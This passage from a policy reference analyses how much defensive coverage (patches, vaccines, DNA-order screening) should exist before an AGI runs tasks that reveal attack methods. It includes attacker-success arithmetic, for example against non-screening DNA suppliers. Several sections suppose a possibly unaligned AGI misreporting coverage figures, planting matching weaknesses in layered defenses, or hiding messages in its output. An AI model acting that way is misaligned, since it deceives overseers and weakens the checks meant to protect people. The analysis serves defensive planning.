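Faster research that cuts four weeks from the start-up brings every date forward by four weeks, while doubling factory output brings the last date forward by 15 weeks. Neither raises coverage above 75 percent, which would take persuasion and better access to care. The 20-week start-up is optimistic, since Moderna's vaccine took 49 weeks from genome to authorization.

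A developer should therefore report "5 million doses a week from week 20" next to the coverage figure rather than add it to that figure. The benefit of those doses depends on how fast the disease spreads before they arrive. Infections that double every week grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. If respirators and cleaner air slowed the doubling to once every three weeks, infections would grow about tenfold in the same time, and many more people would still be uninfected when the first doses arrived.

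## How much coverage is enough for each kind of threat

Putting defense first requires a coverage threshold, which is the coverage defenders must reach before a task that reveals methods of attack may start. No single percentage suits every task. If a tenth of the world's computers lack a patch, the damage may be tolerable when thieves attack one machine at a time, but a worm could still spread through all the unpatched machines. The worked cases below use invented numbers for illustration, except where a source is named.

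### Separate targets

Some attacks hit one victim at a time and don't spread from there, such as most ransom demands on small firms. If attackers choose firms without knowing which are protected, the expected harm in a year is

H = N × a × L × u

Suppose each of 2 million firms has a 5 percent chance of being attacked in a given year, and a successful attack costs a firm $100,000. With no defense, the firms lose $10 billion a year. They lose $2 billion if the defense covers 80 percent of them and $1 billion if it covers 90 percent. Each additional percentage point of coverage saves $100 million, no matter how many firms are already covered.

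Since the danger never drops suddenly, a developer has to decide how much loss is tolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points to a figure already in law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the example, a limit of $1 billion gives a coverage threshold of 90 percent. This is only a rough guide, because SB 53 counts the damage from a single incident, while H is the total from a year of separate attacks.

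Losses no longer fall in proportion to coverage if attackers can find the unprotected firms but have time to attack only some of them. If criminals can manage 50,000 attacks a year and there are 2 million firms, coverage could rise from zero to 97.5 percent without preventing a single attack, because 50,000 firms would still be exposed. If AI lets criminals attack every exposed firm, each added point of coverage reduces losses again, but from a much higher starting level.

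### Threats that spread by themselves

An infectious disease or a computer worm behaves differently. Let R be the number of new cases that each case causes when nobody has a defense, and e the defense's effectiveness. If a share c of the population has the defense, each case causes R × (1 − ce) new cases. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which happens when

c > (1 − 1/R) / e

With R = 3 and e = 0.9, the threshold is 74 percent. A population above it has herd immunity, which *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* describes as protection from a major outbreak even though some people are not immune.

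| Coverage needed to stop growth | Defense always works | 90% effective | 60% effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R = 2** | 50% | 56% | 83% |
| **R = 3** | 67% | 74% | Impossible |
| **R = 5** | 80% | 89% | Impossible |
| **R = 10** | 90% | 100% | Impossible |
| **R = 20** | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the outbreak would grow even if everyone had the defense. Measles comes close to this limit. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* calculates that, with a vaccine that is 95 percent effective after two doses, stopping measles takes about 88 percent coverage if R is 6 and nearly 100 percent if R is 19. At R = 60, the highest value in the paper, 98.3 percent of people would have to be immune, which is more than the vaccine can achieve.

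Measures that lower R also lower the vaccine coverage needed. If respirators and cleaner air cut R from 3 to 2, a vaccine that is 90 percent effective needs to reach 56 percent of people instead of 74.

Coverage just above the threshold still allows a good deal of harm. If each case causes an average of r new cases and r is below 1, one introduced case leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) cases, including itself. With R = 3 and e = 0.9, that is 40 cases at 75 percent coverage, about 6 at 80 percent and about 2 at 90 percent. An attacker who releases the pathogen in 50 places multiplies these totals by 50. At 70 percent coverage, which is below the threshold, a single case could start a large epidemic. A developer should also allow a margin because nobody knows R for a pathogen that hasn't spread yet. If R turns out to be 5 instead of 3, the threshold is 89 percent, and a population with 80 percent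 coverage could still have a large epidemic.

For a worm, R is the number of machines that each infected machine infects before someone disconnects it. A correct patch blocks the worm almost completely, so e is close to 1 and the uncovered share has to be below 1/R to stop the spread. But R can be far higher than for any disease, because a computer can try to infect thousands of others in an hour. If each infected machine could infect 50 more, coverage would have to exceed 98 percent. Qualys found 9 percent of known exploited flaws still open after a year, and an uncovered share that large would let any worm with R above 11 spread.

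### When mixing is uneven

The formula holds only if everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else, as *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* states. But unprotected people often live near one another. Suppose that 90 percent of a country's people live in districts with 95 percent coverage, and the rest live in a district with 50 percent. National coverage is 90.5 percent, well above the 74 percent threshold, but each case in the poorly covered district causes 1.65 new ones, so an outbreak there keeps growing. Polio persists in this way in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where the remaining chains of transmission run through groups and places where immunization has long been low, according to allAfrica's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*.

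The threshold also depends on who gets the defense first. *Comparing the impact of vaccination strategies on the spread of COVID-19* simulated a vaccine that was 90 percent effective against a virus with R = 2. Stopping the spread took 61 percent coverage if people were vaccinated at random, 48 percent if households were targeted, and 89 percent if the oldest went first. A government may still have good reason to start with the oldest, because they are the most likely to die.

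Connections in computer networks are even more uneven, because a few machines connect to a huge number of others. In simulations on part of a real map of the internet, *Immunization of complex networks* found that protecting a random 25 percent of machines cut infections by less than half, while protecting the best-connected ones worked far better. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* says that random protection has to reach almost every machine. It proposes picking machines at random and then protecting a random neighbor of each. Well-connected machines are neighbors of many others, so this tends to find them without a map of the network.

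Defenders rarely get to choose which machines are protected. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* compares ordinary antivirus software to random protection, because users decide for themselves whether to keep it up to date, and suggests this is one reason viruses survived for so long despite it. Patches that owners must choose to install probably spread in a similarly haphazard way. These results apply best to malware that spreads through existing links, such as email contacts, and less well to worms that try addresses at random. For linked systems, though, a developer could set two coverage thresholds, for example 99.9 percent of the most connected servers and 90 percent of everything else.

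### An attacker who needs only one gap

Someone who wants a dangerous piece of DNA needs only one supplier to make it. If a share u of suppliers don't screen and the attacker tries n of them at random, the chance that at least one fills the order is

1 − (1 − u)^n

With 5 percent of suppliers not screening and 20 tries, the chance is 64 percent.

| Chance that an attacker succeeds | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
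|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20% of suppliers don't screen** | 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| **5% don't screen** | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| **1% don't screen** | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| **0.1% don't screen** | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance of success below 5 percent over 20 tries, screening would have to cover more than 99.7 percent of suppliers. The formula also allows for an attacker approaching the same supplier more than once. An attacker who never does so has a slightly better chance, 68 percent if there are 100 suppliers and five don't screen.

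An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one try. In that case, raising the share of suppliers that screen doesn't help until every supplier does. Sentinel aims for strategic ambiguity to keep attackers uncertain.

The risk of getting caught limits the number of tries. Suppose each refused order has a chance d of leading the police to the buyer. An attacker who keeps trying until success or arrest then succeeds with probability

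u / (u + (1 − u) × d)

If 5 percent of suppliers don't screen orders and refusals have no consequences, an attacker who keeps trying will always succeed eventually. The attacker's chance falls to 34 percent if one refusal in ten leads to an arrest, and to about 10 percent if half do. Reporting suspicious orders, as the new American policy requires, can therefore make up for a lot of missing coverage, but only against attackers who have to guess which suppliers don't screen.

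The same arithmetic applies when an attacker has several ways into one organization. Anterola and colleagues use it for a criminal who can trick an employee or exploit a flaw. If the first has a 10 percent chance of working and the second has a 5 percent chance, a criminal who tries both has a 14.5 percent chance of getting in. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination and planning than building a comprehensive defense.

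### The same coverage against different threats

| Coverage | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate targets: harm compared with no defense** | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| **Disease with R = 3, defense 90% effective: new cases per case** | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| **Disease with R = 10, same defense: new cases per case** | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| **One gap needed, 20 random tries: chance of success** | 99% | 88% | 64% | 18% |
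| **One gap needed, attacker knows where it is: chance of success** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Coverage of 80 percent stops the milder disease but does almost nothing against someone looking for a careless DNA supplier. Before choosing a coverage target, a developer therefore has to consider what an attacker could do with the answer to a particular task.

Some answers make several kinds of attack possible. Thieves could use a list of Windows flaws to attack one company at a time, but someone could also use it to build a worm, as the makers of WannaCry did with a single flaw. The task then has to meet the highest threshold for any of those attacks. A developer might be able to narrow the task instead, for example by asking only about flaws that a worm could not use.

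### Layers of defense

If one defense can't reach its threshold, a second may catch what it misses. Two independent defenses that each stop 80 percent of attacks would together miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), and a third such defense would reduce that to 0.8 percent.

The calculation is too optimistic if the layers fail in the same places. Suppose that a fifth of the population lives in poor districts, where each defense misses 60 percent of people, and that each misses 10 percent everywhere else. Each defense still misses 20 percent overall. But 36 percent of people in the poor districts are missed by both, as are 1 percent of people elsewhere. Together they make up 8 percent of the whole population, twice the share if the defenses failed independently. If both defenses missed exactly the same people, the second would add nothing and the figure would be 20 percent.

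With polio, fighting has disrupted both vaccination and the surveillance that is supposed to catch the outbreaks vaccination fails to prevent. The *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, 2026) estimates that 14 million children have had no vaccine at all, most of them in conflict-affected places such as Afghanistan, northern Nigeria, Somalia and Yemen. Northern Yemen had 30 cases of one vaccine-derived type of polio in the first ten months of 2025, and health workers could not run a vaccination campaign in response. Insecurity also delayed the shipment of samples to laboratories.

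Neglect has a similar effect on computers. A firm too short-staffed to install patches probably hasn't set up its firewall properly or tested its backups either. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each phase of a cyberattack, and acknowledge that their model leaves out correlation between the phases.

An AGI that may be unaligned would be another shared cause of failure if it designed both layers, because it could leave a matching weakness in each. It is safer to combine defenses that have different designers and depend on different people. For example, a screening rule for DNA suppliers and better ventilation in schools are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

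### What to count

The right measure of coverage depends on how the threat works. Suppose 990 shops would each lose $10,000 in an attack and 10 power companies would each lose $10 million. If every shop has the defense and no power company does, coverage is 99 percent by number of organizations but about 9 percent when weighted by potential losses.

| Kind of threat | Main figure to report | Figure that could mislead |
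|---|---|---|
| **Separate targets** | Share of the possible losses that the defense prevents | Number of protected organizations |
| **Threats that spread** | Coverage in the worst-covered group, and among the best-connected people or machines | National average |
| **One gap needed** | Number of suppliers or machines without a working defense | Market share |

Calculating any of these figures requires a full list of what could be attacked, which scanners don't provide. Suppose scanners detect 80 percent of a country's machines and show that 95 percent of those have a patch. Actual coverage could be anywhere from 76 percent, if none of the undetected machines has the patch, to 96 percent, if they all do. A developer should plan for a figure near the bottom of that range, since an owner who has lost track of a machine is unlikely to have patched it.

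Inspectors can estimate how many devices they have missed by comparing two lists. If a scanner finds 600 devices, a visit to the same sites finds 500, and 300 appear on both lists, the best estimate of the total is 600 × 500 / 300, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 800, so about 200 devices are missing from both. This works only if the lists are independent. A forgotten device in a locked room is likely to be missing from both, so the true number is probably higher than 200.

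Testing suppliers gives better evidence than asking them. If inspectors place realistic test orders with 300 randomly chosen suppliers and all 300 refuse, the inspectors can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of suppliers would fail. Showing that fewer than 0.1 percent would fail takes about 3,000 tests. There are at most a few thousand suppliers, so inspectors would have to test all of them to reach that level of assurance.

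Inspectors also have to show that they would notice a failure. The polio commission wants evidence that each region is free of wild virus and would have detected it if it were there. Karachi had no cases of paralysis from wild polio in the first ten months of 2025, yet sewage samples showed that the virus was still spreading there. A report from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2023), a partnership of governments and health organizations, describes models in which adding good sewage testing made it possible to be highly confident about 16 months sooner that the virus was gone, compared with even perfect reporting of paralysis. Partly for this reason, the commission agreed to replace a fixed wait of three years without detections with reviews of surveillance quality about every six months. Software disclosure deadlines still use a fixed waiting period, as the polio program once did.

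### Are there published thresholds?

No AI company or government appears to have published a figure for how much defensive coverage must be in place before hazardous AI research begins. Corsi and colleagues list factors that favor attack or defense, including access to a model and the strength of regulation, but leave measuring them to later work.

AI companies publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model has to be able to do before stricter safeguards apply. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks. One of OpenAI's applies if a model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's applies if a model helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy at the time had no threshold for cyberattacks. The research organization METR found that, of 12 companies' policies,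 9 had conditions for halting deployment and 8 for halting development. Outsiders find it hard to check whether these thresholds and conditions have been met, because companies often rely on their own private tests.

Few of these thresholds contain numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined an earlier version of Anthropic's policy and found a clear quantity in only one threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic had not said how it would measure that acceleration.

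A model that finds software flaws can do more damage when 50 percent of machines have the patches than when 99 percent do, but a capability threshold measures only the model's ability, which is the same in both cases. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to including coverage because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how many targets are exposed. Anterola and colleagues also estimate expected harm, by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the loss from each success. Coverage could be factored into the chance of success. But their numbers for cyberattacks are illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological attacks. There would also be too little evidence to set a coverage threshold for biological tasks.

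The nearest working example is the containment of poliovirus. Some laboratories and vaccine factories will need to keep the virus after its eradication, for research and other purposes. WHO (2022) requires them to have three layers of protection: a secure facility, high vaccination coverage in the surrounding area, and local conditions that make spread less likely, such as closed sewers. At least 90 percent of infants must receive one dose of inactivated vaccine for now, and two doses once countries stop using the live oral vaccine.

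This is a real numerical coverage condition on hazardous biological work. The regional health agency PAHO explains that, under an earlier version of the rules, a facility could enter the certification process only if its country had already shown that the coverage and environmental conditions were in place. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Key points and Frequently asked questions on containment* (2025) repeats that host countries must provide evidence for all three layers.

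WHO's advisers on containment call the 90 percent figure precautionary and open to change as evidence accumulates, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative. They add that one standard doesn't protect different populations equally, and that a facility should consider poorly vaccinated communities nearby. The inactivated vaccine also doesn't produce immunity in the gut, so vaccinated people may still pass on the virus, and the condition does more to prevent paralysis than to stop the virus from spreading.

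The polio rule would be hard to apply to an AGI. National authorities decide how large the area around a polio facility is, and a limited area can work because an escaped virus would spread outward from the laboratory. A stolen list of software flaws could reach another continent within a second, so the area would have to cover the whole world. WHO also knows which virus it is protecting people from, whereas an AGI might reveal a threat that no existing vaccine stops.

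### Who could certify coverage?

The AGI shouldn't certify coverage, because it may be unaligned and might report whatever figure gets the task started. Its developer shouldn't either, because it has spent money on the system and may fear that a rival will finish first. The owners of the vulnerable systems also have a conflict of interest if they have promised to patch them.

Several bodies share the work of polio certification. A national authority audits each facility every year and renews its certificate every three years, in consultation with the global commission. Separate national committees check data on vaccination and surveillance, and regional commissions review their reports. The outside review matters because the ministry of health, which nominates the national authority, may want to keep its country's vaccine factory open.

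The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication has been willing to contradict the program it judges. The eradication program's plan for 2026 aimed to stop wild polio that year. At its November 2025 meeting, the commission called this highly unlikely and said it could not certify eradication before 2029 even if the program succeeded.

For AGI tasks, national cybersecurity agencies could certify coverage for patches, NIST or IBBIS for DNA screening, and health agencies for vaccines and respirators. None has a mandate to certify coverage for this purpose. They would need access to private data, the right to run surprise tests, and money that doesn't come from the developer. Anterola and colleagues similarly write that an oversight body can enforce common thresholds only if it has audit powers and can impose consequences.

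Certification could itself give attackers useful information. If inspectors suddenly ask every hospital about one obscure component, attackers will look for a flaw in it. The certifier should measure broad groups of defenses on a regular schedule, so that its questions don't reveal which task a developer has in mind.

A certifier should also approve only what it can confirm beforehand. In April 2016, 155 countries switched from an oral polio vaccine against all three types of the virus to one that left out type 2. The program had set conditions for a safe switch, including that countries destroy their remaining stocks of the old vaccine within three months afterward. Several didn't, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2024) later judged that this probably started some outbreaks and was key to the overall failure. Reported coverage was also misleading. The Democratic Republic of the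 Congo had reported 90 percent coverage with the old vaccine, but an outbreak in 2017 and 2018 showed that children in the affected areas had been poorly vaccinated.

A draft evaluation from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2024) calls the switch an "unqualified failure". Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus reached 53 countries and paralyzed more than 3,300 children, mainly because the program could not stop them. Health workers could at least go back to a type 2 vaccine where outbreaks occurred. A developer has no comparable remedy after an offense-revealing answer leaks, so a promise to finish installing a defense after the task starts shouldn't count toward the threshold.

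Certificates need an expiry date, because coverage falls as children are born, machines change owners and filters wear out. A three-year certificate may suit a polio laboratory, but a coverage figure for software could be out of date within weeks of the next major release, so the certifier would have to check it again shortly before the task begins.

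## Whether to wait, restrict the results or leave the task undone

A developer who finds that coverage is too low can wait for it to grow, run the task and limit who sees the results, or leave the task undone. Waiting is consistent with putting defense first, but each day of delay does some harm, and after a while further waiting adds very little protection.

### When another day of waiting stops paying

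The following rule was devised for this reference as an illustration. It builds on the coverage model and uses invented costs. It applies when harm is proportional to the uncovered share u, as with attacks on separate targets. Threats that spread by themselves or need only one gap require a coverage threshold instead.

Let q be the chance that the task's results reach an attacker, and H the harm that would follow if nothing were covered. The expected harm from starting the task today is q × H × u. Let k be the loss from one more day's delay, such as a day without the task's benefits.

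Waiting can shrink only the removable part of the uncovered share, u − f. That part halves every h days, so it shrinks by a fraction λ = 0.693/h each day. One more day of waiting lowers the expected harm by qHλ(u − f), and it pays as long as

qHλ(u − f) > k

Suppose H is 1, so that costs are fractions of that harm, q is 5 percent and k is 0.0002. If H were $100 billion, each day of delay would cost $20 million. The simple fit to Qualys's patching data gives h = 15.5 days and f = 9 percent. With these values, the first day of waiting lowers the expected harm by about 0.002, ten times its cost. The daily gain shrinks as coverage grows and stops exceeding the cost around day 52, when about 18 percent of systems are still uncovered.

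| Half-life of exposure | Waiting stops paying | Uncovered share then | Expected harm then | Expected harm plus cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 days** | Day 31 | 13% | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| **15.5 days** | Day 52 | 18% | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| **30 days** | Day 72 | 26% | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| **60 days** | Day 84 | 44% | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| **100 days** | Day 66 | 67% | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| **365 days** | At once | 100% | 0.050 | 0.050 |

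As adoption slows, the worthwhile wait first gets longer, because people take longer to install the defense. Once the adoption half-life exceeds about 60 days, the worthwhile wait gets shorter, because each extra day protects too few people to justify the delay. Above 158 days, no wait is worthwhile. At 365 days, even the first day of waiting does less than half as much good as harm.

The rule only compares starting today with starting tomorrow, so following it doesn't make it safe to start while everyone is exposed. When adoption is very slow, both options are bad, which is a reason to restrict the results or refuse the task rather than to wait longer.

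In Qualys's data, for example, the half-life of open flaws lengthens from 18 days to about 60 after day 28. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile at that point, when 35 percent of the flaws are still open. The expected harm at the start is then about 0.018, twice the figure from the simple fit.

Comparing one day with the next can mislead a developer when adoption starts slowly or the defense isn't available yet, because the first days of waiting gain almost nothing and later ones may gain a lot. In those cases the developer should add the expected harm to the loss from delay for each possible start date and compare the totals. For example, if the makers will release a patch in 30 days and it then spreads with a half-life of 15.5 days, waiting until day 82 brings that total to about 0.025, half the expected harm of starting at once.

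### What the task has to be worth

The task's value must also exceed qHu, the expected harm when the task starts. A developer who is still planning the wait should add the loss from the delay to qHu, which gives the last column of the table.

Suppose a task is worth 0.03, or $3 billion if H is $100 billion. With a half-life of 15.5 days, the developer should wait until day 52 to start, because the combined loss from harm and delay is then about 0.019, less than the task is worth. With a half-life of a year, starting at once has an expected harm of 0.05, which is more than the task is worth. Coverage would bring the harm below 0.03 after about 305 days, but the loss from delay would by then be 0.061, about twice the task's value. The developer would have to lower q or give up the task.

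### The attacker's preparation time

Attackers can't always use new knowledge immediately, and owners keep installing the defense while attackers prepare. If preparation takes 14 days, the relevant figure is the share of systems still uncovered 14 days after the start. The developer in the first example could then begin on day 38 instead of day 52. About 26 percent of systems would be uncovered on day 38, but only 18 percent by day 52, when the attacker was ready.

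For software, the time attackers need is close to zero, since Xiao and colleagues got a first working exploit from a patch in under an hour. Someone planning a biological attack has to obtain materials and equipment and learn to use them, which could take months. That delay helps defenders only if a defense is spreading in the meantime.

### How far to trust the numbers

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to calculations of this kind. An insurer can estimate the odds of a car accident from past accidents, but nobody has comparable records, or a precise model, for catastrophic AI risks. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

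The objection is serious for the stopping rule, because it means a developer can't confidently use the formula to choose a start date. If q is really 0.5 percent instead of 5, waiting stops being worthwhile within the first day. If q is 50 percent, waiting is worthwhile until day 103. With q at 50 percent and a half-life of a year, waiting is worthwhile for about 770 days, although the task would then have to be worth 0.30 to justify the harm and delay.

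The formula is more useful for showing how the answer changes. Only the ratio of k to qH matters, and doubling it makes the start exactly one half-life earlier. Getting the ratio wrong by a factor of two therefore matters little for a browser that updates itself within days, but a great deal for hospital equipment.

The ratio also depends on who calculates it. The developer loses the most from delay, while other people suffer most of the harm. In the first example, a developer who counted only a tenth of the harm would start on the first day. This is a good reason for an outside body to choose the numbers as well as certify the coverage.

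### Temporary or lasting restriction

The rule assumes that the developer can keep the knowledge from attackers for as long as it likes. People who study AI misuse disagree about whether anyone can do this, and about what to do if no one can.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, favor lasting restriction for the most dangerous capabilities. They would let a technology spread widely if it favors defenders, but not if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put engineered pathogens in the dangerous group because cures take longer to develop than threats. They also include attacks on power and water systems, where fixes can go uninstalled for decades, a delay they call "patch lag". To keep these capabilities from terrorists and small rogue states permanently, they propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting the files that contain a trained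 model, and building safeguards into AI services.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), agrees that most of the danger is real but doubts that such restrictions can last. The best AI models cost more every year, but matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government trying to stop the spread would have to monitor a growing number of people, and its efforts would become less effective over time.

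Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and says society should use it to prepare. People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread or by forecasting the capability earlier. Under the stopping rule, forecasting is less disruptive, because owners can start installing defenses before the developer has a task to delay. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short or the preparations too hard, especially if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together.

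*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends adaptation as a complement to restricting what AI can do. Society can make harmful uses harder to attempt, defend against those that happen, and limit the damage afterward. Only some of this counts as coverage. Backup power may not make a hospital harder to attack, but it reduces the harm from an attack on the grid, so it lowers H instead of u. Bernardi and colleagues also want companies to release models in stages to give society time to adapt. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be irreversible.

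Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject nonproliferation as a policy. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restriction can't gain more time than that. As a precedent, they point to automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match. These tools have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them, partly because defenders know their own systems best.

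The history they describe gives reason for optimism about organizations that repair their own code. But they also accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies are poorly defended, and that resilience requires many bodies to act together, which American government does badly. Resilience is itself a set of defenses that people must adopt, including some of the slowest to spread. In the hypothetical example of benchtop synthesizers, about 95 percent of the old machines would still be in use after six months.

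Much of the case against nonproliferation concerns state power. Kapoor and Narayanan fear licenses for AI models, limits on what researchers may publish, and a permanent expansion of government control. A company causes none of these by deciding not to ask its own AGI a question, or not to publish the answer. So a developer could agree with them about public policy and still hold back a particular result for two months.

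### If the AGI itself is the attacker

Toner says that her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. Societies have often adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

For a possibly unaligned AGI, the argument applies to only part of the danger. If the AGI's answer leaks, human attackers get new knowledge, and the time before the leak is a buffer in which defenses can be installed. But the AGI has the knowledge as soon as it works out the answer, and may have had it before anyone asked, so there is no such buffer against the AGI itself. Delaying the task protects people from the AGI only if the defenses installed in the meantime would also stop it, and if it hasn't weakened them.

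Narayanan and Kapoor think that defenses against misuse will also protect against misaligned AI. This is partly right, since a patched server is harder for a person or an AI to break into. They also expect that an AI system will have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with more important ones. That is weak reassurance about a system that might behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm, though they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it. They concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, which they consider a far more speculative danger.

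The stopping rule has the same limitation. The chance q includes leaks by the AGI, for example if it hides a message in its output, and vetting employees doesn't reduce that risk. If people have a 5 percent chance of leaking the results and the AGI has a separate 2 percent chance, cutting the human risk to 1 percent still leaves q at about 3 percent.

### If a rival may find it anyway

Waiting loses much of its value if a rival is about to produce the same knowledge. The developer gives up months of benefits, and the attack comes anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think voluntary halts in AI development will fail, because armed forces want the capabilities a halt would prevent and no country can check that the others have stopped.

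The risk that a rival gets the result first is probably the best objection to waiting, and it raises k in the rule. Suppose a rival has a 0.1 percent chance each day of doing so, and that this would cause an extra loss of 0.2 because defenders would have had no warning. This adds 0.0002 to the daily loss from delay, which doubles k. In the first example, the developer should then start on day 36, when 27 percent of systems are still uncovered, instead of day 52.

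Only harm that an earlier start would prevent belongs in k. If the developer's results would let software makers repair flaws before the rival's customers could exploit them, delay adds to the harm. But if the rival's discovery would do the same damage whenever the developer starts, it gives the developer no reason to hurry.

The chance that a rival will find the same result also doesn't make the developer's own discovery harmless. In the example, there is a 95 percent chance that the rival still hasn't found it by day 52. Even if the rival were certain to find it later, the timing would matter. Among Qualys's customers, 86 percent of the flaws were open at the start of the curve and 13 percent were open half a year later, so a leak at the start would expose more than six times as many machines as a rival's leak six months later.

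Every developer can also use the excuse that others might start early. If five developers start early for this reason and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 23 percent.

A government can reduce the competitive pressure not to wait by making rivals wait at the same time. In June 2026, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's newest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) calls this response improvised and argues that the government should prepare standards for evaluating models before the next crisis. But a halt on releases wouldn't stop a company from running an offense-revealing task internally, or bind a developer in another country.

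### Limiting who sees the results

Restricting the results lowers q, which reduces the need to wait. If q falls from 5 percent to 1 percent in the first example, waiting stops being worthwhile on day 16, and the combined loss from harm and delay drops from 0.019 to about 0.009. Restriction helps even more when adoption is slow. With a half-life of a year, the task worth 0.03 has an expected harm of 0.01 if started immediately, so it now passes the second test.

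The simplest restriction is to tell fewer people. If each person has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking the results, the chance of a leak is about 1 percent for a group of 10, 5 percent for 50 and 95 percent for 3,000. Real leaks aren't independent, since one badly protected computer can expose everyone's copy, but the group still has to be small.

Anthropic's attempt to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview seems to have failed on its first day. According to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a small group of outsiders reportedly got into the model the day it was announced, using ordinary, well-known techniques. The Next Web reports that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the access extended beyond those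 systems.

Fortune (2026) reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told the magazine that a leak was nearly inevitable because giving 40 companies access probably meant giving it to thousands of people. The outsiders got access to a model, which is in one way worse than getting a list of flaws, because a model can keep finding new ones. But a company can cut off access to a model, while it can't take back a copied list.

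Restricting the results to a small group reduces the value of the task as well as the risk, because ten people can't repair thousands of programs.

### Releasing fixes without the findings

A developer could keep the AGI's findings secret and release only the defenses. For example, it would send each software maker a patch rather than publish a list of flaws. It would also advise a health ministry to buy respirators and a particular class of drug, without naming the pathogens that current medicines don't work against.

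This works best when the defense reveals little about the weakness behind it. Better ventilation doesn't point to any one virus, and rewriting a program in a safer language doesn't show which of its many old errors an attacker could have used. An ordinary patch is a poor candidate because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the weakness. An unusual drug purchase may also hint at the threat, though a ministry can make the hint less useful by buying several drugs at once.

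Secrecy also makes a possibly unaligned AGI's work harder to check. A reviewer who doesn't know what a patch is for can confirm that the program still runs, but not that the flaw is gone. Someone other than the AGI therefore has to see both the finding and the fix, and that person could leak them. The same problem arises at the ministry, where officials may refuse to spend millions on unexplained advice.

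### One field at a time

Defenses in different fields spread at very different speeds, so the developer can divide its tasks and start each when its field is ready. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks' lead may have been enough for the companies that used Mythos to repair their own software. That estimate is optimistic when other owners have to install the repairs, but biological defenses such as vaccines and stockpiles still need much longer.

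Holding every task until the slowest field is ready would cause large losses. If the software task in the first example had to wait two years for biological defenses, the extra delay would cause a loss of about 0.136 and lower the task's expected harm by less than 0.005.

The developer can also divide its questions more finely, for example by asking about browsers that update themselves before industrial controllers, or about one type of flaw before another. These divisions are hard to maintain because products as different as browsers and routers share code. A general method for finding flaws is even harder to confine, since an attacker could apply it to any program. The AGI's answer to a narrow question may also contain more than the developer asked for, so someone has to read it before sending it to the people working in that field.

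### Differential access

Differential access means giving defenders more powerful AI capabilities than the general public gets, with limits that depend on the risk. For medium-risk capabilities, the developer checks users' identities, records what they do and unlocks only the functions they need. For example, a security researcher might be able to use the AI to test whether a flaw is exploitable but not to plan a whole attack.

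At the strictest level, almost nobody uses the system directly. Its operator instead offers services, such as simulating a hostile state's attack on a power company and telling the company what to repair. This suits an AGI that may be unaligned, because the operator can read every result before releasing it. The drawback is that the power company must give the operator, and through it an AGI that nobody fully trusts, access to its most sensitive systems.

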